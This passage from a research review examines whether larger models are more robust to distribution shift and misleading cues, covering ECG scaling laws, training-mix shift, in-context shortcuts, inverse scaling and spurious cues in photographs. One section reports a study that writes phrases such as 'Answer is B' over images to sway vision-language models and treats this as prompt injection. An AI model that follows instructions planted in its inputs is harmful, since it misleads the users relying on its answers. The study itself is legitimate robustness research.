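Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, come closer to the question. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. They pretrained more than 120 models, from 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on a dataset of 2.3 million ECGs called CODE. Some were ResNets and some transformers. Half of the configurations used supervised training, in which a model learns from doctors' labels, and the other half used self-supervised training, in which it learns from the recordings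 alone. For familiar and shifted test data separately, they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β,

where D is the number of training recordings and E the floor. The second term is the excess loss due to limited size, and the third is the excess due to limited data. Multiplying N by ten leaves a fraction 10^−α of the size term, so a larger α means that the term shrinks faster.

The table converts some of their exponents for supervised transformers into the effect of a tenfold increase.

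| Test data | α | Size term removed by 10× parameters | β | Data term removed by 10× recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE (familiar) | 0.943 | 89% | 0.129 | 26% |
| PTB-XL, heart rhythm | 0.703 | 80% | 0.024 | 5% |
| CSN, irregular heartbeats | 0.349 | 55% | 0.013 | 3% |
| MIMIC-IV, risk of death | 0.028 | 6% | 0.011 | 3% |

Increasing model size and adding data both help less on the shifted data. On the PTB-XL rhythm test, the model-size exponent α is 75% of its value on familiar data, and the data exponent β is 19%. On CSN, the figures are 37% and 10%. A single κ can't match both ratios. These exponents suggest that the gains from size carried over better than the gains from data, contrary to most of the evidence from images and text.

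However, a large α can mean that the benefit of size runs out early. On CODE, going from 10,000 to 1 million parameters removes almost 99% of the size term, and the supervised models' loss is indeed nearly flat beyond about a million. After that, only more data helps much. The exponents also depend on the estimated floors, and they don't show how large each term was initially.

The pattern changed with self-supervised training. The average β on shifted data was 16 times as large as with supervised training for transformers, and 4 times as large for ResNets. Self-supervised transformers had a larger β than α on most of the shifted datasets. The effect of extra parameters also depended on architecture. To match the reduction that a ResNet gets from ten times as many parameters, a transformer would need about 19 times as many with supervised training and 288 times as many with self-supervised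 training. An estimate of the effect of size for one kind of model may therefore be of little use for predicting the effect for another.

Li, Bonassi and colleagues also fitted the loss-to-loss curve to each shifted dataset. The average κ was 0.13 for both kinds of supervised model, 0.27 for self-supervised ResNets and 0.47 for self-supervised transformers. At these values, halving a model's excess loss on familiar data would lower its excess loss on shifted data by about 9%, 17% and 28% respectively. But supervised and self-supervised training minimise different losses, so their values of κ aren't strictly comparable.

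They describe a κ below 1 as diminishing returns, referring to proportional reductions in loss, whereas Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe it as increasing returns, referring to absolute reductions. In the invented example with κ = 0.8, halving the excess familiar loss removes only 43% of the excess unfamiliar loss, even though each nat of reduction in familiar loss lowers unfamiliar loss by more as the model improves.

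The measured losses are less tidy than the exponents. This table gives the lowest loss that supervised transformers reached in each size range:

| Parameters | CPSC2018, heartbeat disorders | PTB-XL, shape of the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–100,000 | 0.303 | 0.194 |
| 100,000–1 million | 0.258 | 0.184 |
| 1–10 million | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| 10–100 million | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Over 100 million | 0.234 | 0.205 |

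Beyond a million parameters, the loss on familiar data barely changed while the loss on CPSC2018 fell a further 7%, which looks like a small gain in robustness from size alone. On the waveform test, the same increase in size raised the loss by 13%. Architecture mattered more than either change. On CPSC2018, a supervised ResNet with fewer than 100,000 parameters reached a loss of 0.182, lower than any transformer in the study, including those with over 100 million.

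Unlike an ordinary test of robustness, these tests involved training a linear classifier on labelled recordings from each shifted dataset, using features from the frozen pretrained model. Larger models produce more features, which gives the classifier more weights to fit. Some tests involve a new task, such as predicting a patient's sex, as well as new recordings. The tests on CPSC2018 and CSN are closer to natural shift because their task is still about heart rhythm. The researchers also reported the best result from any point in training, and someone deploying the model might not be able to identify that point.

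### A shift in the training mix

The term "distribution shift" can also refer to a change in the training data. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use it this way. They trained language models on text alone, then attached an image component and continued with a mixture of text and captioned images. The models had 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. After the switch, the loss on captions fell below what a smooth baseline would predict, and the loss on text rose above it. They model this departure from the baseline as

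± B₀ · N^−γ · ρ(R) · Φ, with ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R).

R is the share of captioned images in the new mixture, and k is how strongly they affect the model compared with text. ρ rises from 0 when the mixture has no captioned images to 1 when it has only captioned images, and Φ rises from 0 towards 1 as training on the mixture continues. The sign is plus for text loss, where the term is a penalty, and minus for caption loss, where it is a gain.

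The exponent γ determines how this departure changes with model size. It is 0.5 for captions, so quadrupling the model's size halves the departure. For text it is 0.02, which the researchers treat as zero.

The caption term is the gain from concentrating the captions late in training, and this gain shrinks as models get larger. The penalty, which is on text, hardly changes with size, so the caption result is not evidence that larger models suffer less from mismatched data.

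Their experiments show both effects. Each model in the table trained on 56 billion tokens, with the same total amounts of text and captions. One schedule mixed the two from the start, with 45% captions. The other began with text alone and then used a mixture with 78% captions.

| Model | Caption loss, mixed from the start | Caption loss, text first | Text loss, mixed from the start | Text loss, text first |
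|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.149 | 1.049 | 3.410 | 3.534 |
| 1 billion | 0.966 | 0.903 | 3.026 | 3.159 |

Starting with text lowered caption loss by 0.100 in the smaller model and 0.063 in the larger one. The larger model did better on everything, but switching to captions raised its text loss about as much as the smaller model's (0.133 versus 0.125).

This result is only indirect evidence about natural shift, because the experiment compares two training schedules on one test set, while a robustness test compares one trained model on two test sets. The text penalty measures how much worse a model gets on a kind of data it has already learned. Larger models could forget text at the same rate as smaller ones and still cope better with text from a new source. Even within the study, lower caption loss didn't consistently bring better scores on tests of image understanding.

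## Misleading cues in the prompts of larger language models

Language models can learn misleading cues from fine-tuning, but also from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that larger models often picked up cues from prompts more readily than smaller ones, although the pattern later reversed on one of the main tests. Results for current model families are mixed.

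### How a prompt can teach a cue

In in-context learning, a user puts some solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new input x, and the model predicts the answer y. With k examples, it estimates

p(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x).

The examples in a prompt change the model's output probabilities without changing its weights. Suppose the prompt contains four film reviews, and the two negative ones happen to end with the same word. The examples then fit two rules, one based on the reviewer's opinion and one based on the last word. If the next review is positive but ends with that word, the rules give different answers.

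Larger models may be more vulnerable to misleading cues because they learn more from patterns in the prompt, whether or not those patterns are useful. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) supports this with experiments that reversed the labels in the prompt's examples but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, while one that relied only on its pretraining would score as well as usual. Small models mostly kept to what they had learned in pretraining, and only larger ones could follow the reversed labels. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to chance but no lower. This ability is useful when a user wants a new labelling, but it causes errors when the pattern is accidental.

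### Planted cues in reviews

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models follow misleading cues in their prompts in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They gave each model four examples and added a common word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the ones with a particular label. They then added the same cue to test examples with a different label. When only the prompt contained the cue, accuracy on ordinary test examples changed by less than 7 points, so a much larger drop when the test examples also contained it suggests that the model was following the cue.

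With the word as the cue, GPT-2 base lost an average of 1 percentage point of accuracy on three sets of reviews, while GPT-2 large lost 34. But GPT-2 base was already at chance, so it had hardly learned the task from the examples either. It could still follow a stronger cue, the sentence, which cut its accuracy on product reviews from 52% to 10%.

The OPT models allow a better comparison because they could all do the task and Meta trained them on the same data. The table shows averages over three sets of reviews and one set of offensive posts.

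| Model | Accuracy without cue (%) | Drop with word (points) | Drop with sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT 13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on cues, but most of their evidence comes from one model and one kind of cue. The misleading word lowers accuracy by a similar amount in the three smaller models and by twice as much in the 13-billion-parameter model. The drop from the misleading sentence hardly changes with model size. With that sentence present, the largest model is right 57.1% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the smallest.

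The paper also reports the same trend in a second task, extracting names and dates from text, but its figures for OPT don't show it. When the task was to find a film's director, the drop caused by a planted word shrank from 15.6 points in the smallest OPT model to 6.6 in the largest.

Models also lost accuracy when the cue was a writing style, such as Shakespearean English, which is subtler and closer to what real data might contain. A cue in just one of eight examples was enough to mislead them.

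### Bets that happened to pay off

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners, chosen from 99 submissions. It attributes the worse performance on two of them to examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading.

In the first, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The ten examples are all answered correctly, but in each one a good bet wins money and a bad bet loses it. The final question breaks this pattern. In one case, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is no, but a model that judges by the outcome will say yes. Small models answered at about chance, and accuracy fell below chance once training used more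 than about 10²² operations.

The other task, Repetitive Algebra, has nine examples with the same answer as the final question, followed by one with a different answer. A model that copies the most common answer gets the question right without doing any algebra, while one that copies the last example's answer gets it wrong. Larger models did worse in some model families (Gopher, GPT-3 and Anthropic's models) and better in others, so the evidence from this task is weaker.

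McKenzie and colleagues use "larger" to mean trained with more computation, which can come from extra data as well as extra parameters. The contest therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

Some of the other winners also suggest that larger models do not always learn more from the prompt. In Redefine, for example, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, apparently because they relied more on what they had learned in pretraining than on the instruction.

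### The reversal at larger scale

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose again on six tasks and rose throughout on one. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | PaLM 1B | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
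|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

The initial fall in accuracy on Hindsight Neglect can't be attributed to size alone, because Google trained the 1B model on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. Among the three models trained on equal data, accuracy rises with each increase in size. Accuracy on this task had also fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 later reached 100%.

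Wei and colleagues speculate that such tasks contain an easier task that competes with the real one. For example, when the real task is to judge whether a bet was wise, the easier one is to tell whether it paid off. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can tell only whether the bet paid off, so it consistently gives the wrong answer. A large model can work out whether the bet was wise. On this account, a model becomes vulnerable to a cue when it can detect the cue but can't yet do the real task.

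Changing the prompt could also remove the problem. One worked example of a redefinition raised the largest model's accuracy on Redefine from 44.1% to 69.1%, about the same as the smaller models' accuracy. When the researchers added an example with step-by-step reasoning to Hindsight Neglect, accuracy no longer fell at any size, and the largest model reached 97.1%.

The models behind these results are several generations old, and given the reversal, it would be unsafe to assume that their trends hold for current models.

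### False rules and unusual examples in current models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, found a weak form of the old pattern in Qwen3. Their test has 3,500 prompts, each with a false scientific rule and several worked examples that follow it. The wording hints that the rule is, say, somebody's personal theory, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to ignore it. The score is

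N_R / (N_R + N_C),

where N_R is the number of answers that match reality and N_C the number that follow the false rule.

As the models grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on a separate test of learning from valid examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, but the score on the false rules fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. These were base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions, so differences in that training can't explain the result. Removing the examples raised the score by an average of 29.8 points, compared with 7.5 for removing only the statement of the rule.

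The drop of 3.5 points is small for a 23-fold increase in size. Common ways of training models to learn from examples lowered the score by up to 15 points, while a method that Li and colleagues designed to teach models when a rule applies raised it by an average of 9.2 points. Following the rule may not always be a mistake, since a user who gives several consistent examples often wants the model to continue the pattern.

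In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They put 32 labelled sentences in the prompt and replaced some or all of them with negated versions, such as "I can't say … that this film is wonderful". They changed the labels to match, so every example was still correct, but the negated ones no longer resembled the test sentences. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test sentences, from the smallest model to the largest.

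| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Original examples (%) | All examples negated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 98.9, 100 | 66.0, 100 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 32, 72 | 96.8, 99.6, 100, 100 | 92.1, 98.2, 100, 99.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 31 | 99.8, 100, 100 | 83.2, 94.6, 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2, 9, 27 | 100, 100, 100 | 92.1, 92.0, 99.4 |

The largest model in each of these families except Llama 2 loses almost no accuracy. Llama 2 70B falls to 87.6%, while the 13B model falls only to 97.3%. The task is easy, though, and the larger models may do better mainly because they understand negation. On test sentences negated in the same way, with matching examples in the prompt, the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models scored nearly 100%, while the 2B models scored 29% and 16%.

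Larger models had a much smaller advantage on hard logic puzzles, where Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the examples and reordered the premises. Llama 3.1 lost 5.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.3 at 70 billion. Qwen2.5 lost more at 14 billion than at 7 billion.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The false rules are consistent patterns that a stronger learner can pick up, whereas the negated reviews follow the same rule as the test and only look different. A model that learns better from its prompt could therefore do worse in the study with false rules and better in the one with negated reviews.

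### Text written over an image

Text inside an image can also influence vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) wrote phrases such as "Answer is B" over the images in two multiple-choice tests, SEEDBench and MMMU. They always named an option the model had not chosen, then counted how often its answer changed.

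| Model | SEEDBench accuracy, original images (%) | Answers changed, SEEDBench (%) | Answers changed, MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7 | 19.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 65.4 | 27.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.7 | 19.6 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 44.1 | 34.3 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.0 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.0 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 33.0 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.9 | 8.7 | 12.6 |

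Every larger Qwen3-VL model changed its answers more often than the 2B model, but the rate didn't rise steadily with size. On SEEDBench, the 8B model changed its answers at almost the same rate as the 2B model. The 32B model's low accuracy on that benchmark suggests that the scoring method didn't suit it, and Wani and colleagues don't rely on its result.

Some changed answers were improvements, because the text sometimes named the correct option. In one run on SEEDBench, the overlays turned 685 of the 2B model's right answers into wrong ones and 881 of its wrong answers into right ones. Larger models may change their answers more often because they read the text better, but that can't fully explain the Gemma 3 results. The 12B model also changed its answers more often than the 4B model when the overlay was an empty box (14.8% against 8.4%).

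Planted words and overlaid text are not natural shifts. Wani and colleagues treat the overlays as a form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input.

### Cues in real photographs

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses real photographs with misleading cues that nobody planted, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking rather than skiing. Models learn these misleading associations in training, not from examples in the prompt. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue. To check each cue, they generated images with and without it, and kept 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the cue.

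They tested 15 models, and two pairs allow a comparison by size within one family. These pairs disagree.

| Model | Ordinary questions (%) | Photographs with misleading cues (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73.1 | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.2 | 31.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.8 | 33.9 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 77.6 | 37.9 | 39.7 |

With only 124 photographs, each score in the middle column has a margin of error of about 8 points, so neither difference between sizes is convincing. The sample is also biased, since GPT-4o failed on all of the photographs. Fine-tuning had a far larger effect than size. Training the Qwen 7B model on generated images for some of the cues raised its accuracy on photographs with other cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its score on ordinary questions by about 14 points.

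None of these comparisons of released models fully isolates size, because models in the same family may also differ in their data and later training. The same is true of a broader comparison, *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 vision-language models from four families on ordinary benchmarks without planted cues. The smaller model had a clear lead, by the paper's criteria, in 375 of 10,434 comparisons on particular types of question. For example, Gemma 3 4B beat the 27B model by 39 points on basic economics. But only 133 of the 375 leads were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons, so many may be noise.
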